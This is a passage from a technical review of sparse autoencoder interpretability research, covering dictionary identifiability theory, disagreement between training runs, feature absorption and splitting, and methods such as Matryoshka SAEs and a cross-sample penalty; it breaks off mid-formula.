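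There is better evidence that dead latents hold training back. When Tang and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, restarting dead latents after 5,000 of the 30,000 training steps led to a lower final loss than ordinary training. Some runs evidently stop at solutions that better optimisation could improve.

Tang's team uses the same framework to explain feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on one special case because another latent fires instead. For example, a latent for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies, which have their own latent. The team proves that if an encoder can produce a latent that fires on all dogs, another encoder can produce one that leaves out border collies. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training tends to produce it. If training does tend to produce it, different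 runs could easily make different exceptions.

### When the data determine the dictionary

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it uniquely, apart from order, sign and scale. Mathematicians found conditions for this before anyone applied SAEs to language models. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, write the data as a matrix product $Y = AX$, where each column of $Y$ is a data point, $A$ is the dictionary and $X$ contains the coefficients. They assume that

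- $A$ is square and invertible, so there are exactly as many dictionary vectors as dimensions;
- there is no noise;
- each coefficient is non-zero independently, with the same small probability, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

Under these conditions, a number of data points proportional to $n\log n$ is enough to ensure, with high probability, that any other factorisation at least as sparse differs only in the order and scale of its vectors.

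The proof uses the rows of $X$, each of which contains one dictionary vector's coefficients over all the data. Because $A$ is invertible, the rows of any other factorisation must be combinations of the true rows. If each true row is non-zero for 10% of the data points, a sum of two rows is non-zero for about 19%. Mixing features makes the code denser, so the sparsest rows are the true ones.

Spielman and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for finding the unique answer, but their guarantee requires on the order of $n^2\log^2 n$ data points, each with at most about $\sqrt{n}$ active coefficients.

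Gribonval and Schnass study a method closer to SAE training. They look for the dictionary of unit-length vectors that reproduces the data exactly with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. This problem is non-convex, so it can have several local minima. They prove that the true dictionary is a local minimum if it is square, its vectors differ enough from each other and there is enough data. Descent will find the true dictionary if it starts close enough, but might not if it starts elsewhere. In two-dimensional experiments, they rarely found false minima unless the data were too dense or the dictionary vectors too similar. They left open whether this holds in higher dimensions.

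SAE dictionaries have far more vectors than dimensions, so neither theorem covers them. Earlier uniqueness results covered such dictionaries but required data for every combination of active vectors. An SAE with 4,096 vectors and 40 active at a time has about $10^{96}$ combinations.

### The restricted isometry property

For a large dictionary, even the codes may be ambiguous. The usual condition that rules this out is the restricted isometry property, which Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, take from the theory of compressed sensing. If $D$ is the dictionary, with columns of length one, the property requires that

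$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

for some $\delta$ below 1 and every code $z$ with at most a given number of non-zero entries. In words, a sparse code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length, which means that any small group of dictionary vectors is nearly perpendicular.

To see why this makes codes unique, suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active latents, give the same reconstruction. Then $D(z-z')=0$, and $z-z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If the property holds for $2k$ entries, the left-hand inequality gives $(1-\delta)\lVert z-z'\rVert_2^2 \le 0$, so the codes are equal.

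A pair of similar latents weakens the property. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the code with entries 1 and −1 has a squared length of 2, but its reconstruction has a squared length of 0.2, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.9. A pair of opposite latents breaks the property completely, because activating both equally gives a reconstruction of zero. Nelson and colleagues cite evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs, since an SAE without negative activations needs one latent for each end of an axis. Pairs of similar latents can arise when an SAE splits a concept into narrower ones.

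Checking the property directly would mean testing every small group of latents, which is impossible for a large dictionary. SAEs also depart from the classical assumptions by leaving part of the activation unexplained and by representing concepts that often occur together rather than independently. The classical guarantees therefore don't apply. This does not prove that SAEs are non-identifiable, because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

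### One dictionary, several codes

Even if two training runs learn the same dictionary, they may activate different latents on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any SAE encoder has an alternative that produces the same reconstructions but activates different latents on some inputs, as long as the data involve the ambiguous part of the dictionary.

Their construction puts four dictionary vectors in one plane. With two active latents allowed and one particular choice of angles, they are

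$$d_1=(1,0),\quad d_2=(0,1),\quad d_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}}(1,\,0.5),\quad d_4=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}}(0.5,\,1).$$

The point $(1,1)$ equals both $d_1+d_2$ and $0.745\,d_3+0.745\,d_4$. Both codes are exact, each has two active latents, and they have no latent in common. A researcher using the first encoder would say that concepts 1 and 2 were present, while one using the second would say concepts 3 and 4.

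The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. In its formal version, all the dictionary vectors lie in a $k$-dimensional space, which would make a poor dictionary for real activations. The formal version also allows negative activations. Standard SAEs don't, and with that restriction the second code works only for points between $d_3$ and $d_4$, so the ambiguity is smaller. An L1 penalty would remove the ambiguity in this case by favouring the second code, whose activations add up to 1.49 instead of 2.

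Some of a trained dictionary's codes can become ambiguous if even a few of its latents have decoder vectors that lie nearly in the same plane. Comparing decoder vectors between runs would not reveal this, so Nelson and colleagues also measure how far two runs agree on which latents are active. They divide the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. For TopK SAEs on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between codes was only 0.40. With 40 latents active per token in each run, this means the two runs shared about 23.

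They also prove that, under two conditions, the dictionaries and codes of two SAEs that reconstruct well enough agree approximately, up to order and sign. The disagreement disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero. The first condition is the restricted isometry property, which must hold only for groups of latents that the data actually activate. The second is that the data must be varied enough to separate the latents. For example, every latent must have two inputs whose codes have only that latent in common. While translating the proof into the proof-checking language Lean, they found that their original assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

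The theorem requires very accurate reconstruction. With 40 active latents, the error must be less than 1% of the largest activation vector's length, whatever the value of $\delta$. The team's SAEs, trained on Pythia-160M, had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on inputs of length one, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40% of the input's length. The theorem explains what would make codes reproducible, but it doesn't guarantee that current SAEs produce reproducible codes.

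### What a one-step encoder can miss

Classical theory assumes that each input gets its best sparse code. An SAE's encoder may miss that code because it works in a single pass, so it can't adjust one latent for what another has already explained.

Consider a ReLU SAE with three dictionary vectors, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The best code for an input along any of them uses only that vector's latent, so the third latent should be silent for inputs along $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, however strong they are. This requires its two encoder weights and its bias to all be zero or negative, but then it can't fire for $(1,1)$ either. If its weights are positive, a negative bias can keep it silent for weak inputs along the axes, but it will still fire for strong ones. A step-by-step solver avoids this by choosing the best-fitting latent, subtracting its contribution and considering the others only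 for what remains.

Nelson and colleagues measured how much this matters on artificial data with 4,096 known concepts in 768 dimensions. They used a version of TopK that keeps the $k$ largest values regardless of sign. Across runs, the dictionaries agreed well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, but the codes from the SAEs' own encoders had an overlap of only 0.49. When the team kept the same dictionaries and computed the codes with a step-by-step solver, the overlap rose to 0.91, which shows that the encoders caused most of the disagreement between codes.

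They then replaced it with a five-step encoder that feeds each provisional code into the next step, an idea Gregor and LeCun proposed for sparse coding in 2010. This encoder and a penalty that keeps active latents closer to perpendicular together raised the overlap to 0.997 and almost eliminated the reconstruction error.

The pattern reversed on real activations. With Pythia-160M and the same version of TopK, the SAEs' own encoders had an overlap of 0.63, compared with 0.40 for the solver. The five-step encoder lowered the reconstruction error but made both dictionaries and codes less consistent than a one-step encoder with the same penalty. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem is optimisation. A simple encoder may also make runs more consistent by limiting the possible codes, even if it misses the sparsest or most accurate one. The team's identifiable SAE combines several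 of these changes, but whether it is a good training method is a separate question.

### Conditions under which SAEs recover the features

Some theorems guarantee that an SAE recovers the true features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for features so rare that almost every input contains at most one. The proof applies to an SAE that has no biases or L1 penalty, uses the same weights for encoder and decoder, and has at least as many latents as there are features. If the numbers of latents and features are equal, the true dictionary is the only best solution, apart from the order of its features.

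They also assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such directions, so a model with 768 dimensions could have no more than 1,536 features, far fewer than the number of latents in most SAEs. The synthetic experiment by Cui and colleagues used 200 features in 20 dimensions, well over the limit of 40. Latents still responded to fewer different features as the features became sparser, so this tendency may hold even where the theorem does not apply.

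An SAE can fail to recover features that occur together. In one of their examples, the feature directions are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third partly cancel, so the activation vector is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent. A better encoder would not solve this, because both sets of strengths produce the same activation vector, which doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

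Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow each input to contain several features, and allow many more features than dimensions. They call a dictionary identifiable if every other valid dictionary either contains the same directions, apart from order and scale, or splits them into finer ones that combine to give the originals (feature splitting). They prove that the dictionary is identifiable if each input contains only a small, fixed number of features, each feature is reasonably strong when it appears, and the directions are nearly perpendicular. The proof also requires that features rarely occur together. For every pair, the share of one feature's occurrences in which the other is also present must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of features.

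With 65,536 features, that limit is 0.4%. Co-occurrence in language seems certain to exceed it. For example, a feature for a particular French word occurs almost only in French text, so a feature for French is nearly always present with it. In a synthetic test with 256 features, where the limit is about 6%, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached the limit.

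They also prove that training can find the features, which most identifiability results leave open. Their algorithm adjusts the biases to control how often latents fire. They analyse a simplified version in which the feature directions are random, the biases are fixed and each latent's output is too small to affect how the others train. With enough latents, every feature has at least one that starts close enough to converge to it within a fixed number of steps. Under these conditions, which latent learns a feature depends on the seed, but training finds every feature with high probability.

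The theorem requires at least about $n^{1.5}$ latents for $n$ features, or nearly 17 million for 65,536 features, and more if features are weak when they appear. Far fewer were enough in simulations where the latents could influence each other, because once one latent has learned a feature, the error no longer contains it and other latents can learn something else. This interaction also makes the outcome depend on which latent learns a feature first, and the proof doesn't cover latents that interact.

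## The view that no single set of features is the correct one

If SAE training has many solutions, one response is to stop asking which is right. Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They see finding features as a search for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which researchers can then divide further.

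Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They argue that SAEs do not find such a set at any dictionary size, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist in the models themselves.

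### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose's main experiment uses the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training data. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42% of their latents, counting a latent as shared only if both its encoder and decoder vectors matched at a threshold of 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%.

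The pairs fall into two fairly distinct groups, close counterparts and latents with little in common. The average similarity was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 when they disagreed. The exact choice of threshold therefore explains only some of the mismatch. An earlier blog post by the same research group, EleutherAI, also reported a looser test with no threshold, which required only that the two matchings agree. More than 30% of latents still failed this test in the largest SAEs, which had about 131,000 latents.

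That post gave 53% as the shared fraction for the 32,768-latent SAEs, while the later paper gives 42%. Both describe the same model, layer, dictionary size, amount of data and matching rule, and neither explains the change. The paper's figure is the one to use, but the 11-point gap is a reason not to read much into small differences between such percentages.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in all, and found that about 35% of the latents in one run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of having a match in each new run, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would still be unmatched after eight comparisons. So some latents recur in many runs and others in almost none. The unmatched share also seems to level off above zero as runs are added, which suggests that some latents would still have no counterpart after more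 runs.

How often a latent fires only partly predicts whether it recurs across training runs. The latents that fire most often are found in all nine runs, and those that fire least often tend to appear in only one. But a good number of the unmatched latents fire more often than the average latent found in every run.

The unmatched latents could still be noise, so Paulo and Belrose checked whether people could make sense of them. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples, then used the explanation to predict which of 200 other sequences would activate it. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many latents found in a single run also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent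 it was paired with in the other run fires on odd characters inside words, and the two have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked their examples to make this contrast as sharp as possible, so the examples show that such latents exist but not how common they are.

### Settings that raise or lower the overlap

The overlap depends on how the researcher trains the SAE. In Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, as did SAEs with more active latents per token. Longer training raised the overlap. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs on MLP outputs agreed more than SAEs on the residual stream, but not in Pythia. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs, though other researchers dispute the size and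 cause of this difference.

Most important for the argument, Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs from different training runs seem to diverge as their dictionaries grow. One would expect them to become more alike if a large enough dictionary could reach a model's true features, as Bricken's team suggested in 2023 that it might.

### Stitching a large dictionary into a small one

Leask and colleagues asked what the additional latents in a larger dictionary are for. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They then used a method they call stitching, in which they added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved.

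If adding a latent to the smaller SAE lowers the error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already supplied much the same information, which the sum now contains twice, and the latent is called a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination would take too long, but cosine similarity predicts the outcome fairly well. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error, and those with a similarity above 0.7 to at least one usually raised it.

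By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE are novel compared with the smallest SAE, which has 768. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3. When "make sure" appears, the smaller SAE's squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the increase in the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

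For the reconstruction latents, the team replaced the old latents with the similar new ones. These swaps mostly made the code sparser. By alternating additions and swaps, they could move in small steps from the dictionary with 768 latents to one with 12,288.

The method also worked on two Gemma Scope SAEs, but with a dividing line of 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 to an existing one would count as different under the usual threshold of 0.7, but adding it would usually make the reconstruction worse. In some models, then, a latent without a match at 0.7 may mostly repeat information from existing ones.

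Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which on its own is an argument for training larger ones. Leask and colleagues needed a second result to show that larger dictionaries have a different fault.

### Taking latents apart

Their explanation uses an invented model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while the combined latent has an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. TopK, which limits the number of active latents, and an L1 penalty, which penalises total activation, therefore both favour the combined latent,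 even if the model handles colour and shape independently.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the team trained what they call a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of another SAE. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each vector from about four of its own 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E, and a latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents that an ordinary SAE of similar size learns directly from the model's activations.

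The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, leaving 45% unexplained by the decomposition. Even if researchers can decompose a direction, the model may not build that feature from pieces. For example, a model with a separate feature for Einstein might still place it close to the directions for science and German, because the three often call for similar predictions. The researchers also had to choose the meta-SAE's size, as with any other SAE, so there is no more reason to consider its latents atomic than those of any other dictionary.

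Leask's team bases its case on features changing with dictionary size, which can happen even when different seeds give nearly the same features at each size. When the team compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a match above 0.7. These SAEs used an L1 penalty and were mostly smaller than Paulo and Belrose's.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting tends to increase with dictionary size. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found two latents for words that start with L, one for lower case and one for upper case. They do not regard this as a defect. Both latents are easy to recognise, and whether one or two is better depends on what the researcher wants to know.

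Absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on special cases, is a bigger problem. In an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent that seems to detect words starting with S fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

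The team confirmed that the model relies on this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent had a far larger effect on how the model spelled the word than switching off any other latent. After they removed the part of the "short" latent's decoder vector that pointed towards "starts with S", switching that latent off no longer had a significant effect.

Tang's team had proved only that absorption is possible. Chanin and colleagues show that training produces it, using artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty recovered all of them. The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 now did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the decoder vector for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. As with the blue square, the L1 penalty favors the mixture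 because one mixed latent has a total activation of 1.41, while two separate latents have 2.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in SAEs that were larger or sparser. The paper's measure probably understates absorption, because it counts a case only if all the general latents are inactive and a single other latent has clearly taken their place. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect biased or deceptive behaviour, because the latent's usual examples don't reveal the cases where it fails to activate.

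Absorption could also explain why runs disagree, if each run makes its own exceptions. EleutherAI suggested this in its blog post. By the time of the paper, Paulo and Belrose doubted that it was the main cause, because overlap and absorption often do not move in opposite directions:

| Change in training | Overlap between runs | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Falls | Rises |
| More active latents per token | Falls | Falls |
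| Longer training | Rises | Rises |

If absorption were the main cause, the overlap should fall whenever absorption rises, but only the first row fits this pattern. The researchers also found no absorption in their own SAEs, although they warn that the usual test was not designed for MLP outputs.

### The wrong number of active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that there is a right number of active latents per token, and that an SAE with too few learns the wrong features. Researchers usually treat this number as a matter of preference. More active latents give a better reconstruction, fewer give a simpler code, and they plot one against the other.

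Suppose feature A occurs in 40% of all inputs but in 60% of those that contain feature B, always with strength 1. The SAE can use only one latent per input, and it uses B's latent when B is present. The decoder's bias can supply A's average, 0.4. But when B is present, the best guess for A is 0.6, so the error falls if B's latent also adds 0.2 of A. If A occurred in only 20% of the inputs with B, the error would fall if the latent subtracted 0.2 of A. Each latent thus includes a little of every feature that is more common than usual when its own feature is present, and a negative amount of every feature that is less common. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, for example, that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

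They tested this on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, about 11 of them active at a time. An SAE with 11 active latents learned the features exactly. An SAE with 5 active latents mixed features in every latent, yet its squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 when it was also limited to 5 active latents. With 18 active latents, some latents mixed features, but many were still correct.

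A better optimiser would not help when too few latents are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the true dictionary is then not a local minimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Gribonval and Schnass proved that the true dictionary can be a local minimum, but their proof requires exact reconstruction, which is impossible with too few active latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with 2 active latents, many latents remained wrong even after the number was raised to 11. Starting at 20 and coming down to 11 gave the correct features.

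In a real model, nobody knows the right number of active latents. The two researchers propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors, which should be lowest when the latents mix the fewest features. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply once the number of active latents fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point also did best at classifying text from a few latents. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The measure is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one, because in some layers it stays almost flat over a wide range. One setting may also be too high for some latents and too low for others, which seems to happen in Gemma 2 2B at 750 active latents.

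This work supports the pragmatic view less than it might seem to. Two researchers who choose 40 and 200 active latents will get different features, which fits that view. But if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the two dictionaries aren't equally good ways to divide the same space, and the one trained with 40 is wrong.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that splitting and absorption are products of a short-sighted training objective and not limits of SAEs as such. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts several dictionaries inside one another. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Leaving out the term that revives dead latents,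 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\mathrm{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i \Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes.

The nesting discourages absorption. In a model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a separate SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary must reconstruct "Lily" without the latents further down the list, so a later latent can't replace the general one on that word. The team's 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE had both a latent for "Lily" and a general female-word latent that still fired on "Lily".

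In Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate was 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The ordinary SAE needed about three latents to represent a first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Most of its quality scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, whereas those of other designs often got worse.

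A large dictionary can keep its general features if smaller dictionaries are nested inside it, as in a Matryoshka SAE. The researcher still chooses the nested sizes, which help determine which features count as general, so the resulting dictionary is not unique. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that nesting does not guarantee the same features in different runs or at different sparsity levels. They trained Matryoshka SAEs in seven successive cycles. After each cycle, they selected the smallest set of latents that accounted for 90% of the estimated influence on the model's predictions, copied and froze those latents' encoder vectors, and restarted everything else. Out of about 65,000 latents, 197 were selected after both of the last two cycles. Because their encoder vectors were carried over between cycles, this overlap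 is not evidence that fresh runs would find the same 197.

### A penalty on overlapping latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty instead. They argue that ordinary sparsity rules look at one input at a time and so can't tell whether a concept has the same latent on every input. Their penalty looks at a whole batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C^2R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big).$$

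Here $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations over the batch, $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder vector is most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two vectors, or zero if that is negative.

In an example batch of five inputs, a general feature is present in every input and a specific feature only in the last, all with strength 1. With a separate latent for each feature, the activations sum to 6. If the specific latent absorbs the general feature on the last input, they sum to $4 + 1.41 = 5.41$, so an L1 penalty favours absorption. Taking the L2 norm of each latent's activations over the batch and adding the two norms reverses the order, giving $\sqrt{5} + 1 \approx 3.24$ for separate latents and $2 + 1.41 = 3.41$ for absorption. The weight $\rho_i^2$ widens the gap because it is 0 when the two decoder vectors are perpendicular and 0.5 after absorption.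 The weight also keeps the penalty from merging unrelated features.

Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty works against absorption under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbing pairs they examined. They tested it on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, and averaged the results over five seeds:

| Method | Absorption | Similarity to nearest latent | Latents per letter | Fidelity of predictions |
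|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

The fidelity score is 1 if the model predicts exactly the same text with the reconstruction as without it. C²R cuts absorption by about two thirds without reducing fidelity. Jin and colleagues write that it has the lowest absorption in this test, but by their own figures the Matryoshka SAE has less. The differences in latents per letter are too small to mean much. With twice the penalty, fidelity began to fall, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suppress real features whose directions happen to be similar.

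The "consistency" in the method's full name, cross-sample consistency regularization, means that a concept keeps the same latent across inputs, not across training runs. The five seeds show that the average scores are repeatable, but they don't show that the runs learned the same latents.

### From disagreement between runs to claims about the model

If two runs differ in more than order and scale, at most one of them can be the complete and correct list of a model's features, so each run is probably incomplete or partly arbitrary. A correct list could still exist. Some latents with no match in another run are interpretable, and Paulo and Belrose infer from this that a single run misses interpretable features. We would also expect this if the model had more definite features than the SAE has latents.

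A simple version of that explanation fails because, in the experiments, the overlap between runs falls as dictionaries grow. If a model had 100,000 equally findable features and each run learned a random selection, the overlap would rise: two SAEs with 32,000 latents would share 32% of them, and two with 64,000 would share 64%. To keep the idea of a definite list, one has to add that every run finds the common features and that the additional latents go to a very long tail of rare ones. This fits the rare latents that appear in only one run. It fits less well with the unmatched latents that fire often, which may be mixtures or splits that training settled on by chance.

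Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between training runs to the non-convex loss, which is a property of the training problem, not of the language model. Chanin and colleagues, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, built artificial data from known features, and SAEs trained on it still learned different ones. An SAE can therefore learn a wrong or unstable dictionary even when a correct one exists.

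The weaker conclusion, that a single run is incomplete, is enough to rule out some uses. One is enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check them for danger. Whether or not a full list exists, a researcher who finds no latent for deception in one dictionary can't conclude that the model has no such feature.

The stronger claim would have better support if a model's own structure allowed more than one correct set of features. Paulo and Belrose mention one candidate, features that no single direction can represent. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange some concepts, such as the days of the week, in a circle. An SAE has to approximate the circle with a few directions, which could differ between runs. Splitting may be another candidate. If a model uses both "starts with L" and "starts with a capital L", neither level of detail is wrong.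 In both cases, several dictionaries could describe the model's definite structure, which is a more modest claim than saying that the model has no definite features.

Agreement between runs would not prove that a single set of features is correct. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs when fewer latents were active, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents push training towards mixed features from any starting point. Runs could therefore agree closely on a wrong dictionary, and a researcher who chose the number of active latents to maximise overlap might end up with one.

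## The view that inconsistency is confined to weak latents and shared subspaces

Figures such as the 30% of latents that two runs share in Llama 3 8B weight every mismatch equally. A latent with no counterpart might be an important detector that the other run missed, or it might rarely fire and change little when it does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to tell these cases apart, and in their June 2026 paper they argue that the latents that don't recur mostly have little effect. They also argue that although these latents differ individually between runs, together they cover much the same part of activation space.

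### Ninety-six runs on one layer

The main experiment uses 96 TopK SAEs for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token. Every run saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. With this many runs, the team could give each latent its own score. They took one run as the anchor and counted how many of the other $N = 95$ runs contained a similar decoder vector:

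$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big].$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ in the anchor run, $d_j^{(k)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $k$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. This score estimates the latent's reappearance probability. A latent with a match in 76 of the 95 runs scores 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it scores at least 0.95 (a match in at least 91 runs) and unstable if it scores at most 0.05 (a match in at most four).

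About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% unstable. The mean score was about 0.75, so the remaining 38% must average roughly 0.6. Most of the comparisons below leave out this middle group. The same paper also reports 45% stable and 8% unstable for the same layer and dictionary size and doesn't explain the difference, so the shares are approximate.

### What unstable latents respond to and how much they matter

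Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what each latent responds to. The unstable latents mostly respond to the surface of the text, such as words that start with "Tor", words that contain "cran", or surnames that begin with "Hart". The stable latents more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles or meanings, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, and words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable latents, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Given only 100 descriptions labelled as stable or unstable, GPT-5 classified 88% of new descriptions correctly.

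Unstable latents also fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable latents. To allow for this when testing their importance, the team set the activations of $N$ random stable latents to zero, and separately those of $4N$ random unstable latents. Going by the average frequencies, the unstable group fires about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group, so the comparison isn't biased towards finding that unstable latents are weak.

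They then measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when given the damaged reconstruction. Removing unstable latents changed both measures only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did far more harm. They ran the tests with and without rescaling the damaged reconstruction to its original length, to check that the harm didn't come merely from a shorter vector.

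In a separate experiment with 21 runs per layer, stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a similar decoder vector in the next layer's dictionary. Linking per-layer dictionaries by cosine similarity therefore tends to match latents that also recur between runs. The share of stable latents rose with depth in GPT-2.

### One plane, two sets of axes

The second half of the argument concerns latents that don't recur individually but together span the same subspace. Suppose part of every activation lies in a plane. Three decoder vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can represent any point in that plane with nonnegative activations, using at most two of them. So can three vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. If one run learns the first set and another learns the second, each vector is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other run, so no cosine similarity between the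 runs exceeds 0.5. By the usual test, the runs have nothing in common. But both sets span the same plane, which we can detect by comparing the planes instead of the vectors.

To look for this in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues first estimated how many dimensions each group of decoder vectors occupies. They used the effective rank,

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

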